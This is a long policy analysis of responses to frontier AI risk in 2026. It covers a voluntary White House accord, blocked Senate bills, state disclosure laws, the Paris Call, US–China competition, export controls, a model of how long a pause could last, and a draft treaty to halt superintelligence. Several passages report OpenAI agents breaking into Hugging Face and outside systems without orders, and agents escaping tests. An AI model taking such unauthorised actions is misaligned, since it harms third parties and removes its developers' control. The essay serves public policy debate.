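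The second layer works only if managers listen to their safety staff. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee might have heard those warnings, which is an argument for the fourth layer, but the accord would not have required the committee to act on them.

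Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start". Sacks, the presidential adviser who had accused Amodei of regulatory capture, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies would not pause. Four months later, seven American companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House, according to AP's *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023). Trump has since discarded much of Biden's AI policy, but he too has responded to fears about frontier AI by asking companies for promises.

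### Why the administration resisted a slowdown

Trump gave several reasons for leaving safety to the companies. When asked why anyone should trust them to regulate themselves, he said "Because they're outstanding people", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He also told reporters that the models were so complex that outsiders would struggle to examine them, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could catch anyone who used them for harm.

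The point about complexity is somewhat persuasive, since METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how fast the company was improving its models. But the same point applies equally to the accord's outside auditors. The FBI can arrest people after they misuse a model, but that does little about agents that escape from a test on their own.

Trump also opposes a slowdown for reasons of economic growth and national power. He vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to matter more than the Industrial Revolution, and his administration fears losing the American lead over China. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists his opposition among the main obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, along with competition and the pursuit of profit.

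The administration had also ruled out an international approach well before the summer's incidents. At a summit in India in February, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke of rejecting global governance of AI in favour of national sovereignty, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

Federal officials had one earlier arrangement for examining new models, an executive order of June 2 that lets companies hand over a frontier model for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before they plan to release it. The detailed framework is confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it.

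In August, five Democratic senators complained of the Trump administration's "haphazard responses" to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Warner's office. An administration that opposes regulation can still put pressure on particular releases, but companies may find that pressure harder to predict than a law because outsiders can't tell what standard the administration applies.

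### The bill that one senator stopped

On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 through the Senate by unanimous consent. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the commerce committee, objected, and a single objection is enough to block a bill under that procedure. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, reports that Warner expected Congress to be away until after the November 3 elections.

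Roll Call describes what the bill would have required:

- An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls.
- Frontier developers would write safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release.
- They would report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in immediate danger.

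Cruz thought this gave the board and the department too much power and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with the growing number of state laws, and he described AI as a race with China. He said he was working on his own bill about catastrophic risk with John Thune, the Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

Nobody held a vote, so the objection does not show that most senators opposed the bill. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, supported mandatory testing in an article published the same day. In 2025 he had introduced a bill that would have put the Energy Department in charge of testing advanced systems, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that refused. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) shows that Hawley's bill went to Cruz's committee exactly a year before the accord.

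Warner's September bill would have gone further than the accord because it was compulsory, and it was tougher than the bill he had proposed in July. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* explains that the July bill would have made companies submit their models for testing, but would not have required them to fix what the tests found or to wait for approval. The September bill still tied the board's access to the release date, so a company could have used a new model for its own research throughout the 45 days, and for as long before that as it liked.

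Negotiators from both parties had considered something stronger earlier that month. On September 10, Gold reported that a bill might appear within a week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). By the next day, the senators disagreed about how far to go (Gold, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026). The draft would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). On the morning of the accord, Everett and Gold reported that the talks had stalled (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

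One House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would create a public register of large frontier developers and require them to report serious incidents within 72 hours. A congressional watchdog would also check each year that auditors remained independent of the AI industry, which partly answers Karpf. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, concludes that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events.

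### What the state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report them (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will also require annual independent audits, the first such requirement in any state (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

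These laws mostly require companies to disclose information. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of revenue for any developer the law covers. But disclosure can give a company's promises some legal force, because California can fine a developer that breaks its published framework. If a framework included a promise to stop training at some danger level, breaking that promise would be illegal. The company could still rewrite the framework first, as Anthropic did with its own policy.

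According to *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025), California's SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols and a means of shutting a model down before they began training it. It would also have banned the release or use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and the legislature passed the milder SB 53 a year later.

The administration objects even to the milder laws. Maui Now quotes a White House statement that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back American AI. In a December 2025 executive order, the administration threatened to withhold federal money from states whose AI rules it disliked. A House draft published in June would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

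Companies reasonably object to following fifty different sets of rules. Replacing the state laws with a strong federal law would address that objection, but removing them without a replacement would leave the accord as the main check on frontier developers in the United States.

### Paris, Manchester and the United Nations

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limit on risk. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

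Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Unlike the Paris Call, his request has a deadline, but he has no power to enforce it.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the third proposal on November 30. He wants countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and plans to use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the prime minister's office, lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

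The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could reach the countries that stayed out of the Paris Call. But it would need the agreement of an American administration that has rejected global governance, and getting that may mean weakening the text. Burnham has also suggested that international principles should come before the British AI law that a parliamentary committee called for in September. That order suits a government that doesn't want to drive companies abroad, but Britain could require safety tests of companies operating there without waiting for the G20.

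### China's reaction and the hotline

China's official reaction to the American calls for a slowdown included calling them a "Cold War tactic". Amodei wants democracies to agree among themselves first and keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. A Chinese official could reasonably see this as an attempt to slow China while preserving the American lead.

The charge suggests that Chinese officials won't accept an agreement from people who describe it as a way to stay ahead of China, as several American supporters of pacing do. It doesn't prove that China would refuse a fair agreement.

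During September's state visit, the two governments agreed on a more modest measure, a hotline for AI incidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted without orders from OpenAI. If similar agents broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an American attack. A quick explanation over the hotline could prevent retaliation, if they believed it.

A hotline does not slow AI development, and this one did not immediately lead to wider cooperation. In early October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite the progress at the summit, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

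### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced AI models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' warnings as evidence.

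The companies have made many such statements. Basu reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The plaintiffs can argue that a business should not impose such a risk on people who never agreed to it.

Private plaintiffs who ask a court to halt AI development face serious obstacles. They can sue under California's unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property, and most of the harm they fear has not happened yet. A judge may also think that elected politicians should decide whether to halt an industry. An order would bind only the companies in the case, so other companies could continue development.

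The strategy has a drawback even if it fails. If courts treat candid warnings as admissions, lawyers will advise executives to stop making them, and the public will learn less about what the companies fear.

Duball reports on another, narrower suit, a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. The plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If they win, careless testing would become more expensive for every developer, which might lead companies to slow down and test more carefully without being ordered to.

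### Which measures could stop a training run?

No official could use any of the measures below to stop a training run in early December 2026.

| Measure | Legal status | Could it stop or slow training? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Only if a company chose to stop after a warning |
| Executive order of June 2 | Voluntary for companies | No, it covers tests shortly before release |
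| State laws | Binding, but only California's is in force | Not directly, though California could fine a company for breaking its own promise to stop |
| Warner's September bill | Blocked | Possibly, if the board set standards for training |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Stalled | It could block unsafe models, which would make some training runs less worthwhile |
| Paris Call | Voluntary | No |
| Manchester Compact and UN framework | Not yet written | Neither proposal asks for it |
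| US–China hotline | Agreed | No |
| November lawsuit | Undecided | Yes, if the court ordered a halt |

Of these measures, only the lawsuit is meant to stop development directly, and it is among the least likely to succeed. Amodei's legislative principles would have more effect than most of the others, but they are not law either.

### Unwilling, or waiting for a disaster?

These responses could mean that governments will not restrain AI development. Presidents from both parties settled for voluntary promises, and Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the strictest state bill. Britain put off its own law. All of them hope AI will bring economic growth, and none wants to hold back while other countries go ahead.

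A more hopeful reading is that governments do act, but late, after warnings and visible incidents. The timing fits this reading, since the accord came about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and its passage about models that hack outside systems follows disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill after the September warnings. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, told reporters that the Senate should return to Washington if AI caused a catastrophe before the election, but that it could otherwise deal with the issue afterwards.

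But the strongest rules came before the attack on Hugging Face. California's law was in force six months earlier, and Illinois lawmakers had already passed theirs. The incidents made politicians act faster but not more forcefully. After the attack, governments mostly produced voluntary agreements and plans for further talks.

Five months is too short to be sure that this will last. Legislation usually takes longer, and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections may help the senators who want mandatory rules, though Trump could veto a bill. There is also public pressure for more. In October, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a new campaign, Team Human, that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. A worse incident would be a better test of the two readings. If governments responded to it with another voluntary accord, the pessimists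 would have a strong case.

Even if the hopeful reading is right, waiting for incidents to prompt rules is dangerous, because it works only if the next serious failure is bad enough to change minds but mild enough to recover from. Governments also take time to turn alarm into rules. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, but the audits start about seventeen months later. If the whole industry improved at METR's central estimate for Anthropic, it would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in thirty-two months.

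People who want governments to be able to stop a training run therefore have good reason to finish the legal and technical work before the next incident. Senators can pass a bill in days if they have already agreed on it, but in September they were still arguing about what it should contain.

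## Would development move to China?

American officials who resisted a slowdown in 2026 repeatedly cited competition with China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium in September on the grounds that the United States would lose its edge. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold AI companies accountable for what they built, but he also thought it was important to stay ahead of China.

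The displacement claim is that if American companies hold back, other developers will reach the same capabilities with less care, so catastrophic risk will not fall. This is a claim about safety, and a country can want to win the race without believing that its victory makes anyone safer.

The argument against pausing could be wrong about how soon Chinese developers would build the same systems, or about how careful they would be. If they took a year longer than American companies would have, the world would gain a year to prepare. If they were just as careful, the United States would lose income and influence, but people would be no less safe. American companies have not set a high standard of care, as the Hugging Face incident showed. But Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, and they could not withdraw a published model that proved dangerous.

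### Rival companies and rival countries

Development can shift to another company in the same country or to another country. In June, Anthropic warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026). Suppose the second American company is two months behind the first. If the first pauses alone for six months, frontier development is delayed by only two months, and the first company ends up four months behind the second.

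An American law could bind every company in the United States, but not Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. Belrose feared that a pause would push research into countries with looser rules. China already has strong developers of its own, so development could continue there without anyone moving.

### What a pause does to an eight-month lead

Suppose the United States is eight months ahead of China and both countries improve at the same pace. If the United States pauses for six months, it keeps a two-month lead, and the world reaches each new capability six months later than it otherwise would.

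If American developers pause for twelve months, Chinese developers catch up after eight and keep going. The pause therefore delays the frontier by only eight months. Its last four months add no further delay and leave the Americans four months behind when they resume.

On these assumptions, the first eight months of a pause would delay frontier AI whatever China did, because China is eight months behind. Development moving to China would cancel only the delay beyond that.

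The result changes if the follower's speed depends on the leader. Let *L* be the lead in months and *h* the homegrown share, the fraction of its usual speed that the follower would keep if the leader stopped. The follower then needs *L*/*h* months to catch up. Until it does, each month of pause delays the frontier by a full month. After that, the follower sets the frontier, so a longer pause adds to the delay only if the follower is still slower than usual.

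| Homegrown share (*h*) | Time to close an eight-month gap | American position after a six-month pause | American position after a twelve-month pause | Delay to the frontier after twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 months | 2 months ahead | 4 months behind | 8 months |
| 75% | 10.7 months | 3.5 months ahead | 1 month behind | 11 months |
| 50% | 16 months | 5 months ahead | 2 months ahead | 12 months |

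If the leader slows down instead of stopping, the frontier is delayed by the same amount before the follower catches up, but over a longer period. If the Americans run at half speed and *h* is 50%, the follower loses half of what it borrows and falls to 75% of its usual speed. It then needs 32 months to catch up, by which time the frontier is 16 months late, the same as with a complete halt.

Real followers may not fit this formula. They could keep learning from the leader's existing models until they caught up, and only then slow down. With a homegrown share of 50%, they would be two months ahead at the end of a twelve-month pause, instead of two months behind. A pause could even speed them up, for example by sending them customers and staff. At 125% of their usual speed, they would close the eight-month gap in 6.4 months.

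### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. The comparison is a rough guide to China's position because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days it took open-weight models to match a closed model's score. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

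Other estimates are longer. Amodei allows for a lead of up to a year, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates up to nine months. The size of the gap depends heavily on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide to general ability, because developers can train on public questions, or on similar ones, without making a model better at anything else.

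A change to a well-known ranking had a similar effect. At the end of October, the testing company Artificial Analysis added harder engineering and science tasks and more private questions to its index. Kimi fell from fourth in the world on the old version to twelfth on the new one. 祁 (2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur, reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that Kimi scored 47 in early December, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. He thinks the new tests may have exposed a gap that the old ones missed, and he suspects that recursive self-improvement is also helping the Americans pull away.

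All these figures measure the age of the American models that Chinese developers have matched. The relevant figure for a pause is how long they would take to catch up from there, which could be longer or shorter. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic had been improving its models at 1.9 times its old pace. If Chinese developers were still improving theirs at Anthropic's old pace, they would need almost six months to match three months of recent American progress.

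Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) suggests the opposite. It compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could. Closed models were doubling their task length every 5.5 months, so open models were 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or 4.4 months, behind. But open models were doubling theirs every 3.9 months. If closed models had stopped improving, open ones would have caught up in 3.9 × log₂(1.74), or about 3.1 months, provided they could keep up that pace without new American models to learn from.

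Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models well ahead of their public ones in November. The American lead may therefore be longer than any of these estimates, although Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

### Chips and data centres

China is much further behind in computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, has capacity equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, which Epoch published in November 2026, puts this at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, still only about 12% of Colossus 2's current capacity.

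China has plenty of electricity but not enough good chips. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei also makes far fewer chips, partly because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte will rise from nearly three times to nine times. Multiplying these ratios gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's total output of computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

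Chinese companies also have Nvidia chips and rent capacity abroad, which narrows the American lead in usable computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China overall, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Research speed does not rise in proportion to computing power, and he estimates that 3.5 times the computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both laboratories start from equally capable models.

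Parrack concludes that the United States has room to slow down because its advantage of several years in computing power matters more than its lead of a few months in research. An American laboratory could match its Chinese counterpart's research with about 29% (1/3.5) of its own chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers. He adds that a slower pace may be a smaller disadvantage than it appears, since OpenAI had already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

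One objection is that China might pool its computing power while American companies could not. If four American companies split their country's total equally, each would have only 2.25 times as much as a single Chinese project. By Parrack's conversion, each company's research would then be about 1.5 times as fast as the Chinese project's, an advantage too small to allow long pauses.

### How much of China's progress is borrowed?

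Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with about a ninth of the computing power. They may be using their chips far more efficiently, or getting part of their progress from American models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that anyone planning a slowdown needs to know what the gap would be if the Americans slowed down. They separate homegrown capabilities from those that come from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage, the use of American models in research, and distillation.

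In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many difficult questions, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and built 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appealed to companies short of chips because they could reuse the answer to one expensive question many times.

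A Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. It also found that the Chinese government encouraged distillation as a way to make AI cheaper (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). American officials had already complained about this at a July meeting in Chengdu. AsiaOne reports that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment.

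They have a point about the technique, which is legal and common in other countries too. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors, but breaking those terms is not the same as stealing trade secrets. Prominent American developers have in turn built products on Chinese open models, according to Hsiao (2026) in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

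People disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, including engineering, algorithms and data. Both sides have an interest in their answer. For example, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed distillation when it asked for tighter controls on its Chinese rivals.

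A developer can use distillation to get close to a stronger model, but will find it much harder to overtake one that way. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow down alone, points out that two popular beliefs conflict: that Chinese progress comes mostly from copying, and that China would race ahead if the United States paused. If the first is true, China can't race ahead once there is nothing new to copy, and American restraint might slow the whole world without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation and proposes that researchers measure how much of each foreign model's ability derives from American ones.

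Nobody has published a reliable measurement of how much of Chinese laboratories' progress is homegrown, but Parrack's figure offers a rough substitute. It implies that an American laboratory would do research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one from the same starting point, so the Chinese laboratory's own speed is about 53% of the American one's. This counts only the difference in chips. Chinese researchers have also invented methods that American laboratories now use, so the true homegrown share may be well above 53%.

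The Americans could also lose their lead without slowing down. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal a model's weights or a company's research secrets, and he thinks the companies are not on course to keep out a determined state. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model at once, whereas distillation yields only part of its ability. A pause could help if companies used it to improve their security. Otherwise, it would leave their best models exposed to theft for longer.

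### Can export controls buy time?

American controls on advanced chips are meant to slow the AI progress China can make on its own. With a longer lead, American companies could spend more months on safety before anyone caught up. Situational Awareness, a series of essays on superintelligence, argues that every month of lead matters for safety and that a tight race is the most dangerous situation.

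Chhabra (2025), who testified to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant factor the United States could control. Under Parrack's conversion, research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power, so halving a Chinese lab's chips would slow its research by about 30%. An eight-month gap would then take more than eleven months to close.

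Some Chinese executives agree that the controls hurt. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also said Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results.

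The controls depend on the government's willingness to keep them. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. In mid-November, Washington announced further restrictions on advanced chip sales.

Critics reply that the controls push China to make its own replacements for the chips it can no longer buy. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips now run popular models and have begun to train some. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is plausible.

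The American Action Forum, a US policy institute, compares the controls with Cold War export controls, which delayed the Soviet bloc's access to technology but did not prevent it. Chinese companies have also found ways around the current rules. In *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China*, a New York Times article summarised in *Op-Ed* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby writes that they rent data centres abroad, combine older chips and copy American advances. He concludes that the United States should work with China instead.

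However, a temporary slowdown requires only a delay. Epoch's figures suggest that Huawei will still be far behind in 2028, and its main long-term remedy, stacking circuits vertically, is not due to appear in a Huawei chip until 2030. The controls will probably still be working if the dangerous period comes in the next two years, but by the 2030s they may have helped to create a Chinese chip industry that the United States can no longer restrain.

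The damage to diplomacy comes sooner. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls to a change in American thinking, from preventing anyone from misusing AI to slowing down China in particular. Chinese experts quoted by Qi think the slowdown itself has the same aim. They see both American camps as trying to contain China, and each new restriction gives them more reason to think so.

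The United States could instead offer to relax its controls in exchange for a mutual slowdown. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should use the threat of holding back China's AI development to get a slowdown that binds both countries. This works only if Chinese leaders believe that Washington would relax the controls in return. Amodei's plan to keep the controls in place gives them little reason to believe that.

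### How long could the United States slow down alone?

The table shows *L*/*h* for a range of plausible leads. Each figure is the total delay American companies could achieve before a Chinese developer overtook them.

| American lead | All Chinese progress is homegrown | Three quarters is homegrown | Half is homegrown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
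| 9 months | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months |

Six to eight months is a reasonable middle estimate of the delay, but the range is wide. Most of the uncertainty comes from the homegrown share, which nobody has measured, and from the difference between public and private tests. Theft of a leading model could reduce the delay to almost nothing, while a large unpublished American lead would extend it.

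Lifland expects Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days to delay the main milestones by about two to five months, which fits within most of this range. American companies could take the twelve-month pause in Gan's model without being overtaken only if their lead is long or Chinese developers depend heavily on them. Lifland wants many years of slower progress, and considers the American lead "nowhere near that long". He is right that such a slowdown would need China's agreement, whichever figures in the table are used.

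American companies could slow down further on their own if they stopped rivals from copying their advances. A Chinese developer with a homegrown share of 53% would then move at about half the usual American pace, however fast the American companies moved. They could slow to the same pace and keep their lead for as long as their advantage in chips lasted. But they would have to prevent distillation and theft almost completely, and distillation is hard to stop while they sell access to their models.

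The government could begin a modest slowdown before settling these uncertainties, test new Chinese models on private questions every month, and let companies speed up again if the gap closed too fast. Chinese developers might hide their best models, so the government would have to end the slowdown while its own companies still had a few months' lead.

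## The proposed treaty to halt superintelligence

A slowdown lasting many years would need the agreement of China and, eventually, of any other country able to build advanced AI. In October 2025 a large group of public figures issued a one-sentence call for a worldwide halt to developing superintelligence. A month later, researchers published a draft treaty that shows what such a halt would involve.

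### The October 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, released the new statement on October 22. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They would keep the ban until most scientists agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead.

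*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) explains that the signatories still want AI tools for specific problems in fields such as health and energy.

The signatories came from different professions and political camps. They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and five Nobel laureates. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatures soon afterwards, and the Future of Life Institute later counted 134,015.

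One signatory, writing in Asia Times, said the statement demanded a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023. Stuart Russell, who also signed, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. For now, a ban and such a requirement would have much the same effect, because nobody can yet show that superintelligence would be safe.

The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed, or how much public support would be enough. In a poll released with it, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the existing unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but some of that 95% may accept a race with rules.

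### Limits on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty. The treaty is meant to stop progress in general AI well before superintelligence, because nobody knows which step would produce it. The United States and China would lead the coalition, each with a veto. A technical body would run inspections and propose changes to the treaty's limits.

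The limits depend on the number of operations a developer uses to train a model:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer hands over its code and data, uses only approved methods, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, though the technical body could make exceptions, for example for self-driving cars |
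| Above 10^23, for further training of a model that existed before the treaty | Banned |

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and the threshold in several US laws is a hundred times higher than the treaty's main limit. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They set the limit low to leave a margin for error and for better algorithms.

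People could keep using existing models, but the separate limit on further training would stop developers from greatly improving them with reinforcement learning.

### Tracking and inspecting chips

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to register every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. It would also have to place these clusters in declared sites that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Sixteen of these chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

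Governments would not have to take ownership of the chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, while the owners of some small clusters might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely.

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared site.

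Inspectors would have to distinguish permitted uses of AI chips, such as running an existing chatbot, from forbidden training. They could install cameras, measure electricity use and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match. They could also require slow connections between chips, which would hinder training because it requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. If inspectors could not verify what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

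Monitoring built into the chips would be less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues think a secure version would take two to five years to develop. Until then, the treaty would depend on in-person inspections.

### Restrictions on research and on countries outside the treaty

The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods for general AI, ways to train a model across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing whatever the technical body prohibited. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

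The ban on chip research addresses part of Belrose's argument about overhang. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would slow improvements in both chips and algorithms, and would let the coalition cap annual AI chip production. A long halt under these rules might therefore create less overhang than a short one without them.

Countries that did not join the treaty could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, which would give them a reason to join. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then take stronger action to disrupt the project. If a member country persistently broke the rules, the other members might disable its chips.

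These threats are more credible against a small country than against the United States or China, where an attack on a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. The treaty would therefore last only as long as both governments preferred it to a race.

### How long, and why not later?

Scher and colleagues set no end date for the halt, which they expect might need to last decades. They suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have spent several years successfully solving alignment problems and experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong protection against misuse and an internationally monitored project to continue the work carefully.

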